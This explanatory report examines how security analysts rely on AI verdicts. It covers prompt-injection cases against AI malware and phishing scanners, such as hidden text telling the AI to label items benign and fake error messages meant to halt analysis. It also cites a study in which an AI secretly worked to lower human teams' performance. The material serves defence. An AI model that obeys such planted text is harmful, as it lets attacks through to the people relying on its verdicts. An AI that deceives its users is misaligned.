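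Researchers who attack AI models usually measure how far the model's performance falls and leave out the reviewer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt seriously with human factors such as trust. They narrowed the list with keywords and a measure of text similarity before checking papers by hand, so they probably missed some. But even if they missed nine out of ten, such papers would make up only about 1% of the list. This leaves little evidence on how reviewers respond when an attacker causes a wrong verdict.

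### A false "harmless" verdict

An attacker can get a wrong verdict by changing the features the AI measures, as in the manipulated scans. If the AI reads text, an attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text inside an item so that the AI treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives the analyst's question and the item's contents together and does not reliably distinguish between them.

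In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The malware contained text asking AI tools to report that they had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program as half-finished and the attempt as clumsy. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the request. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the company's analysis system flagged the file as malicious and added that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack", which gave the reviewer another reason to distrust the file.

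Check Point called this the first documented case. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of the security company Cisco Talos, instead identifies the first as FRUITSHELL, another malicious script, which contained text falsely describing it as harmless. At least four other attackers copied that text word for word into nine more scripts. Fetterman counted 84 samples of such malware, in four families, between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the AI's output in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

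A 35% success rate could be enough to make the AI harmful. Suppose an AI would normally catch 95% of these files, and the text turns 35% of its correct verdicts into "harmless". Its recall would drop to about 62%, well below the break-even point. Analysts who behaved like those in Bono's trial would then miss about 25% of the files instead of 18%.

Phishers have tried the same thing. On 6 September 2025, someone sent an email posing as a Booking.com invoice, with an attachment that exploited a Windows flaw Microsoft had patched in 2022. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that hidden text instructed any AI reading the email to classify it as benign and described it as a routine, low-risk invoice. IT Brew, a trade publication, describes a less direct method, in which phishers hide innocuous text on subjects such as sportswear to make an email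 look harmless to a filter. The person it interviewed said they had seen a few dozen examples that week but had not seen the method work.

Hidden text means the AI and the reviewer are judging different emails. An analyst who opens a screenshot sees only the invoice. If the AI has followed the hidden text, she also gets a "harmless" verdict, perhaps with an explanation that repeats the attacker's description of the email. Bono's planted errors looked much like this to the analyst. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with manipulated explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

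### Security logs and summaries

Attackers can reach an AI through a security log, without sending anyone a file. The log records what outsiders send to an organisation's systems, including the usernames they try and the web addresses they request, so attackers write part of it when they attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) injected text into 120 malicious log entries and asked GPT-4o mini to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response.

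Blunt orders to the model never produced a "benign" label. The most effective of the subtler texts produced one for 68% of the malicious entries, leaving the model's recall at 32%, close to the invented 30% in the table above. When the researchers marked the log fields as untrusted data and told the model so, the share of malicious entries labeled benign fell to 15%.

Summaries were even easier to corrupt. In 96% of cases, one kind of text led the model to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed, but it never led the model to give an explicit "benign" label. Monitoring software that looked only for wrong labels would have missed all of these summaries. A reviewer might miss them too, because they contain no verdict to question. She would have to open the log, which the summary is supposed to save her from doing.

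Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence on average forced the model to choose from a few fixed answers. It cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 27% to 12%, but that average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would use the others. When tested on the text that had fooled the classifier 68% of the time, this defence still let through 33% of attacks, while marking the fields as untrusted let through less than half as many. A SOC that chose its defence by average performance would have made the wrong choice against that attack.

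The researchers generated the logs themselves. GPT-4o mini was a small model and is now well out of date, so newer models may resist these particular texts. But attackers can write new ones, and the experiment did not let them learn from the model's responses.

### When reassurance backfires

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs small programs for customers on its network, found that some customers' scripts contained reassuring notices addressed to AI. Many of these scripts set up proxies, which route traffic through another computer. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), researchers added such notices to 100 scripts they already knew to be malicious or abusive, then showed the scripts to seven AI models.

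The notices sometimes lowered detection. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without them and 67% with a moderate number. But blatant use of the notices backfired, because some models treated repeated claims of innocence as a sign of fraud. Another cheaper model's detection rate rose to 91%, and detection across the models reached 99% when the notices made up a large part of the script.

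Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67% to 53% in the conditions that most favoured the attacker. The drop probably overstates the effect of the notices, because those conditions included many of the largest files, which the models judged badly anyway. Detection was nearly 100% for small scripts and between 12% and 18% for the largest, where a few malicious lines could get lost among thousands of legitimate ones. A reviewer can see a file's size, and based on these results she should give a "harmless" verdict on a very large script much less weight.

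Every script in the test was malicious or abusive, so the test could not measure false positives. A model that became more likely to flag scripts containing notices to AI might have flagged harmless ones too. The language of the notices also affected some models' verdicts. One model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the notices were in Russian, which could lead to unfair verdicts on Russian-speaking developers.

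### Keeping the item's text away from the AI

Fetterman advises defenders to build tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Cloudflare recommends removing code comments before analysis, asking about specific kinds of abuse, and comparing the claims in the text with what the code does. Pandey and Bhujang want the AI to cite the log fields that support a "benign" judgment, so that a reviewer could see when the only support is text the attacker typed.

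Removing suspicious text protects the verdict but can destroy useful evidence. Someone sending an ordinary invoice has no reason to tell an AI how to rate it, so an email that includes such instructions is probably malicious. The tool should flag them for the reviewer even if it hides them from the AI. They don't always indicate an attack, since an article about prompt injection, for example, may quote real ones.

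In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) recommends running the AI in an isolated lab in case a sample hijacks it. He also makes the analyst responsible for verifying findings, even when the AI plans and carries out all the other work. Giving the analyst this responsibility is sensible, but it helps only if she verifies the findings well. If she just rereads the AI's explanation, she may only be checking whether the attacker wrote a plausible story. Zeltser suggests hiding earlier reports from the AI so that it doesn't reuse their conclusions, but people also tend to reuse conclusions they have read.

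### A missing verdict

An attacker may only try to stop the analysis. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs and gives its operator remote control. The program contains 38 fake system messages, many of them about technical failures. They are meant to make an AI examining the file treat its session as broken, so that it stops early or refuses to continue. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

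When SentinelLABS published its report in June 2026, Apple's built-in protection recognised this exact file, but the VirusTotal engines that examine files without running them did not, so an AI analysis could have made a difference. SentinelLABS explains the purpose of the messages but doesn't report testing whether they worked.

ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes another attempt, in which a Russia-aligned group attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that included a decoy request for dangerous information. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET also mentions a software package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text the AI could process.

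In Cloudflare's tests, some of the more advanced AI models returned garbled answers or refusals when given the most extreme volumes of reassuring text. The models had not judged the scripts harmless, but software that blocks only scripts clearly labeled "malicious" would have let them through.

How much an attacker gains depends on how an item with no AI verdict is handled. If the system sends it to an analyst marked "not analysed" and she examines it as she would without AI, she should miss about 18% of attacks, based on the figures from Bono's trial. If she takes the missing verdict as a sign that the AI found nothing, she may miss closer to 46%. The experiment with prescribing software suggests that people can make this mistake. If the system closes items without a "malicious" verdict, all of these attacks get through.

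Organisations can remove most of this advantage by sending every refusal or failed analysis to a human reviewer. Many failures will have innocent causes, such as damaged files or software faults, so the extra work could be considerable. Attackers could also cause failures on purpose to add to reviewers' workload. ESET similarly suggests that attackers might steer AI agents towards actions that require human approval and exploit the delay.

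### A flood of false alarms

In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server more requests than it can handle. *RADAMS* (2021) applies the idea to people and calls it an "informational denial-of-service" attack. The attacker sets off so many alerts that operators cannot give the important ones enough attention.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the AI raised 125 alarms, of which 80 were correct. If an attacker adds 400 harmless items that the AI also flags, the total rises to 525 alarms and precision drops from 64% to 15%. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them grows from about six hours of work to about 26.

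The AI still catches the same share of attacks, so its recall would not reveal the problem, which is a rise in b, the chance that a reviewer dismisses a correct alarm. If overloaded analysts dismissed half of the correct alarms, they would miss about 50% of attacks even with a recall of 95%. If analysts accept wrong "harmless" verdicts as often as those in Bono's trial did, the AI cannot reduce misses at any recall once b is higher than h.

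A deliberate flood of false alarms would be hard to recognise because many security operations centres already deal with something similar. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, often have false alarm rates above 95%. An attacker may therefore benefit from the existing false alarms without causing any.

The effect can also last long after the alarms stop. Security teams often quiet a noisy detection rule by adding exceptions to it, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections. If an attacker provoked enough false alarms of one kind, the defenders might add an exception that later suppressed the alarm for a real attack. Giving each exception an expiry date would limit the damage, though a tired team might renew it anyway.

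A security operations center (SOC) that responds to a flood of alerts by letting the AI close them without human review could solve its workload problem but make a tailored attack easier.

### Trust that grows and fades

Reviewers tend to rely on an AI more after a run of correct verdicts and less after a few obvious mistakes. Ordinary correct verdicts build trust, so an attacker can benefit from it without doing anything. The analysts in Bono's trial saw only 25 emails. Suppose analysts accepted 70% of wrong "harmless" verdicts after a year of good results, instead of 46%. The break-even recall would rise from 82% to 90%, and they would miss 53% of the tailored attacks in the table instead of 36%. An AI that performs well on ordinary attacks can therefore make reviewers more vulnerable to tailored ones.

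Fan and colleagues, who reviewed the adversarial research, also found in simulations that the timing of attacks affects how much they harm people working with an AI. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, studies how attacks on an AI can make people trust it and rely on it less. In a SOC, this would lead analysts to dismiss correct alarms, much as a flood of alarms does.

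*Learning to Lie* examines a more powerful adversary, the assistant itself. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI that was secretly working against them. The AI learned to predict how their trust would change and used its predictions to make the teams perform worse. An attacker who only sends emails to a company has far less control, because he doesn't choose the AI's verdicts on other people's messages and usually can't see how the analysts respond. To run the same kind of attack, he would first need to compromise the AI.

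Even an outside attacker can benefit from the fact that analysts hear about false alarms much sooner than about missed attacks. Analysts' trust in the AI's alarms can fade quickly, while their trust in its "harmless" verdicts can survive many successful attacks. The attacker can keep using the same method until someone traces an attack back to one of those verdicts.

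## Do explanations and confidence scores help reviewers catch wrong verdicts?

Explanations and confidence scores help reviewers catch wrong verdicts only under fairly narrow conditions. A score can point a reviewer to the AI's ordinary mistakes, but when an attack fools the AI, the wrong verdict may also get a high score. An explanation tends to make people accept more verdicts, including wrong ones, unless it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out. Against an attacker, it also matters who supplied the evidence the explanation cites.

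### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 1,000 verdicts marked 90%, for example, about 900 should be correct. With calibrated scores, a reviewer could accept the verdicts marked 90% quickly and spend her time on those marked 60%.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use scores this way. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half also learned how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

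Participants who saw no score relied on the AI about equally whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw scores used its answers more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even when the researchers hid the AI's prediction and asked participants only whether to let the AI decide. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so the score could change few of their answers. When it was unsure, they had reason to rely on their own judgment, but the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Overall, participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. A low score is more useful to a reviewer who knows something the AI does not, such as an analyst who knows that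 her company has never dealt with the supplier named on an invoice.

Other research on scores is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which confidence scores barely affected trust, while the AI's stated and observed accuracy mattered more. In another study it describes, people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared overconfident. Overstated confidence can help when people under-rely on good advice, but it would be a dangerous way to present verdicts on attacks.

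### Why a tailored attack can get a high score

Calibration is measured over a group of verdicts, so a confidence score can look well calibrated even when the AI is wrong about every input from an attacker. Suppose an AI marks 10,000 emails "harmless, 99%" in a month, and 9,900 of them are harmless. The score is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then finds a wording that always gets this verdict and score, and uses it in 20 malicious emails. The AI is wrong about all 20, but its accuracy on the whole group only falls to about 98.8%.

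Attackers can also make a confidence score less accurate by sending more of the kinds of emails that already get through. If the 100 malicious emails in that group became 500, the AI would be correct about 95% of the time on emails it marked 99%.

Developers often correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with its results on a set of labelled examples. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did this for an AI that judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive. In each of their samples of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest scores, so the scores picked out ordinary mistakes well. But the people who wrote these reviews were not trying to fool a classifier. A phisher who can test drafts against the same filter that screens the target's email would keep the ones it scores "harmless"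 with high confidence.

A different kind of score measures how closely an item resembles the AI's training data. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed people such a "reliability score" next to an AI's assessment of a skin lesion. In one example, a lesion scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability, a warning that the image was unlike those the AI was trained on. This kind of score could expose an attack that differs from the training data, but it would offer less protection against a phishing email copied almost entirely from a genuine one.

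### Explanations that persuade

A reviewer might expect the explanation for a wrong verdict to make no sense, which would expose the error. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 recruits, though many did not pass the screening questions. Participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted supporting words or passages in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

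On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and with highlights added the figure was 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, so people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

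### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

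In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference, since people could solve them easily without it. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help, presumably because following it took too much work. When the researchers changed the colour of the route after it hit a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

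Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A rough formula for this account says that checking is worthwhile when

p × k × L > e

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, k is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong verdict, and e is the effort of the check. Suppose an analyst thinks 2% of "harmless" verdicts are wrong, a check would catch half of those, and each missed attack would give her an hour of extra work. A check then saves her an average of 36 seconds of later work, so she would skip a two-minute check but do one that took 15 seconds.

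This accounts for both sets of results. A beer review takes seconds to read, so checking whether the highlighted words support the AI's answer is about as much work as judging the review itself. The explanation saves no effort but still makes the answer more convincing. Tracing a highlighted route through a large maze is much faster than finding one, so people check it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion from 29 tasks in earlier studies. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but an answer with a confidence score worked too. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

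They also point out that some answers are easier to verify than others. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, an analyst can check in seconds whether a flagged link leads to a fake login page, but no single detail can show that an email the AI has cleared is safe. Explanations are therefore least able to help reviewers when the AI clears an attack, which is the error attackers most want.

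An attacker can also change k. In the maze studies, a wrong answer always came with a route that visibly failed. But if an attacker fools the AI with a copied logo in an email, the logo will appear in the AI's explanation, and an analyst who checks will find it in the email and become more confident in the wrong verdict.

### Links to sources

Language models can support their answers with links as well as reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each participant saw answers prepared with GPT-4o, some deliberately wrong.

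| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones. Only links reversed this, and adding an explanation to the links seems to have removed most of their benefit in helping participants reject wrong answers.

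Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. A SOC tool could display the evidence beside the verdict so that analysts don't need to click. The links in the experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages that nobody had planted. A phishing email also contains links, and if an AI cited the sender's website as a source, the analyst would be checking the verdict against content the attacker controls.

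Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave population figures that put the share at about half. A better model may contradict itself less often and still be wrong, so reviewers can't rely on contradictions to catch errors.

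### Arguments for both sides

A one-sided explanation gives the reviewer no help in imagining that the verdict is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried having the AI argue both sides. They used claims about topics on Wikipedia that people had written to fool other people, so the material was adversarial, though not tailored to the AI. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims with one kind of help:

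| Help | Participants correct when ChatGPT was right | Participants correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A correct explanation from ChatGPT raised people's accuracy by 26 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 14. Showing arguments for both sides removed that loss but also about half of the gain. Wikipedia passages did at least as well as the two-sided arguments, but people took about 2.5 minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for ChatGPT's explanation.

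Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right about the items being reviewed. If the AI is right about 95% of claims, these rates imply that people would judge about 84% correctly with the explanation, 78% with the passages and 72% with the two-sided arguments. If it is right about only 30%, the recall assumed earlier for tailored attacks, they would judge about 51% correctly with the explanation and just over 61% with either of the other two displays. These estimates are rough, with only 16 people per group, but they show how a display could perform best in a trial on ordinary items and worst during an attack.

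In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the same idea with a newer model, DeepSeek R1, and science problems too hard for most participants to solve. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58.0% with an argument for the answer and 46.9% with arguments for and against. They also accepted more right answers with arguments for and against than with no explanation, 67.7% compared with 60.4%.

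Showing people the model's full reasoning seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as showing them two-sided arguments did, although Palod and colleagues say that only two-sided explanations helped. Overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups, and sensitivity (d′) was between 0.5 and 0.6 in both, compared with about 0.2 for people who saw no explanation. The main difference was that people who saw two-sided arguments were more reluctant to accept an answer. They accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, while people who saw the full reasoning accepted 54.0% of wrong answers and 75.0% of right ones. That reluctance is useful where missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, but each group had only 25 people, and the difference in wrong answers accepted amounts to about seven judgments.

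Two-sided arguments work best when the AI argues badly for the wrong side. Some of Si's participants noticed that both arguments supported the same answer. Others were misled when ChatGPT invented a fact, such as when it moved a baseball manager from fifth to third in a ranking. More capable models may be harder to catch. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A well-argued case for "harmless" is therefore weak evidence that an email is harmless.

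### Telling reviewers about the AI's limits

Warning reviewers about an AI's weaknesses is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Ventura and colleagues gave each of 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to the skin lesion AI and asked them to rate 15 of its predictions. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could sharply change the prediction for the same lesion. Attackers exploit this kind of weakness when they alter images.

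The warning had some effect on how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. Compared with the group given the least information, the difference was significant on three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. The warning had no clear effect on overall trust in the system. The particular cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introductions added only about 3%.

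Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the researchers never told them which predictions were correct. Participants also rated the predictions without deciding whether to accept them, so the study can't show whether the warning would have prevented a mistake.

General disclaimers look even less promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. It also describes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model with plausible false information added to its answers. Those who relied on it too much tended to read the task carelessly and copy whole paragraphs, and some accepted false statements despite hesitating over them. A disclaimer gives such users a reason to hesitate but doesn't help them find the error.

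People learn more from experience with an AI if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model arguing for the right answer persuaded them 67% of the time and the model arguing for a wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants relied heavily on the model from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. An analyst who rarely hears about missed attacks is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

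### One suspicious email

Suppose an employee reports a fake DocuSign notice asking her to sign an invoice, and the AI wrongly calls it harmless. The analyst's screen could support or challenge that verdict in several ways:

| Shown beside the verdict | What the sender can do about it |
|---|---|
| "The branding and wording match a genuine DocuSign notice." | Copy the branding and wording |
| "Harmless, 97% confident" | Revise the email until similar drafts pass |
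| "DocuSign's domain did not sign this message." | Very little, without access to a DocuSign account |
| "We have no order from this supplier." | Very little, without access to the company's records |

The reason about branding is the most dangerous of these because it is fluent and accurate, and the sender supplied everything it mentions. Bono attached reasons of this kind to the errors he planted. His trial can't show how much damage the reasons did, because the analysts who could read them also saw the verdicts.

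The sender can't set the confidence score directly, but he chooses most of what the AI bases it on. He may not need access to the company's filter if he can practise on a similar one. The score also gives the analyst nothing to check. If it is calibrated on ordinary mail, a high score on a "harmless" verdict means that most emails like this one are harmless, which would also be true of a malicious email that imitates them well.

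The missing signature is different because the company's mail server checks it. Senders can attach a cryptographic signature to an email showing which domain signed it, and an outsider can't produce DocuSign's. The analyst can see the conflict between a DocuSign logo and an unrelated domain almost as easily as she can see that a route goes through a wall. But the display has to name the domain, because "signature valid" alone would reassure her even if an attacker had signed the email with his own domain.

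Even DocuSign's signature would not prove that the invoice was legitimate, since a fraudster could open a real account and send it from there. The company's purchase records would be better evidence, but they can be wrong or incomplete, and an attacker who had broken into the supplier's email might refer to a real order. The analyst would have to call the supplier on a number she already had.

Some detectors already use outside facts. *PiMRef* (2025) describes one that compares emails with a knowledge base, but its user study had only 20 volunteers. All of them had computing backgrounds, and none were trained security analysts.

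A tool that displays such facts should run the same checks on every email, including those the AI clears. If the AI chooses which facts to show and an email fools it, it could mention the matching logo but leave out the missing signature.

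## Which changes to the order and effort of review reduce over-reliance?

Reviewers accept fewer wrong verdicts when they judge an item before seeing the AI's conclusion, and they correct more of the AI's mistakes when a correction takes no extra work. Both changes also tend to make reviewers reject some correct verdicts. If people independently examine only the items on which the AI has low confidence, an attack that makes the AI confident will avoid that examination.

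### Judging before seeing the verdict

In judge-first review, the analyst opens an email with the AI's verdict hidden. She looks for evidence, records "malicious" or "harmless", and ideally notes her main reason. She then sees the AI's verdict and keeps or changes her answer.

The order of review should matter because a verdict influences where people look. An analyst who starts with the verdict "harmless, the branding matches a genuine DocuSign notice" will probably check the branding and find that it matches. If she starts with the email alone, she may notice the sender's domain first. She can then compare the verdict with her own reading, and a conflict gives her a reason to look again. But people grow attached to answers they have given, so judging first could make them reject good advice.

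*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Two groups worked through 12 classroom scenarios with written advice from an AI, half of it misleading, and a third group worked without AI. For each scenario, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and Yan counted an answer as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices.

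| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a sign of low engagement and recommended calling on students at random. Participants who read this advice first had an interpretation before they had weighed the notes and the finished work. A later prompt to reread the scenario, with the chance to change their answer, did not make up for seeing the advice first. As a group, these participants still copied nearly half of the misleading advice.

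The misleading advice resembled a well-made false "harmless" verdict: it was fluent and plausible, with one central error. But the results are harder to apply to a SOC because participants had no time pressure and half of the advice was wrong, whereas nearly all of an AI's "harmless" verdicts on emails are right. An analyst who has to record a first judgment on hundreds of ordinary messages may start clicking "harmless" without reading them, and the procedure would then give her no protection.

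### Other ways to make people think first

Judge-first review is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" before committing to a conclusion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these designs with ordinary ones, in which the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in photographed meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one of the three designs, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

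| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used correct suggestions less. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a short delay may work as well as judging before seeing the AI's suggestion.

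Buçinca and colleagues also report that people did best on questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, a finding based on correlations between ratings and performance. On average, participants rated their liking for the forcing designs at 3.62 out of 5 and for the others at 3.78. This difference was not significant, although participants did find the forcing designs more complex. Reviewers might complain about such a procedure, but these ratings don't suggest they would refuse to use it. However, participants gave the ratings after 13 questions, and reviewers could find 30-second delays far more irritating over a year.

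The designs may also help some reviewers more than others. The fall in over-reliance was statistically significant only among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, and these people liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

### What judging first costs professionals

Experts may stick to their first answers more than trainees do. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their own. The dermatologists who kept most of their wrong answers had also judged first.

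The radiologists who judged first took no longer than the others. But they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Disagreement between a reviewer and an AI is a good reason to involve someone else, so a review system could send such cases to a colleague automatically. For life-threatening findings, seeing the AI's answer first had little influence, perhaps because radiologists check for these carefully anyway.

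The drawback of judging first is clearest when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that scored about 87% to 90% alone. Clinicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who first worked alone scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its analysis. The 3-point gap was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

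Judging first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to a minute and a half and became statistically significant. An extra minute matters little in a difficult diagnosis, but a moderator may have less than a minute for the whole decision.

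Their trial also showed that in some judge-first systems, the reviewer's answer can sway the AI. Clinicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. Although its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. If a deceived analyst tells a chatbot that an email looks harmless and then asks for its opinion, it may agree only because of what she said. The AI should therefore produce its verdict before it receives the reviewer's.

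In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Yan's experiment, judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 point when the advice was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of verdicts are wrong. In the earlier example of 882 cleared emails, about 2.7% of the "harmless" verdicts were wrong, so judging first would slightly reduce accuracy. But if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and judging first is better. The 1.0-point loss is uncertain, however. Yan's confidence interval includes a loss of roughly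 12 points, which would raise the threshold to about 7% even with that weighting.

### The effort of disagreeing

The order of review makes little difference if a tired reviewer agrees with the AI to save work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured this temptation in the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Participants compared greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with tables from company reports. Half only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones.

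Participants who had to enter a correction flagged fewer figures, so they let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly raised the amount of evidence they wanted before they disagreed with the AI. This may not matter when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but it does when the AI has called an attack harmless.

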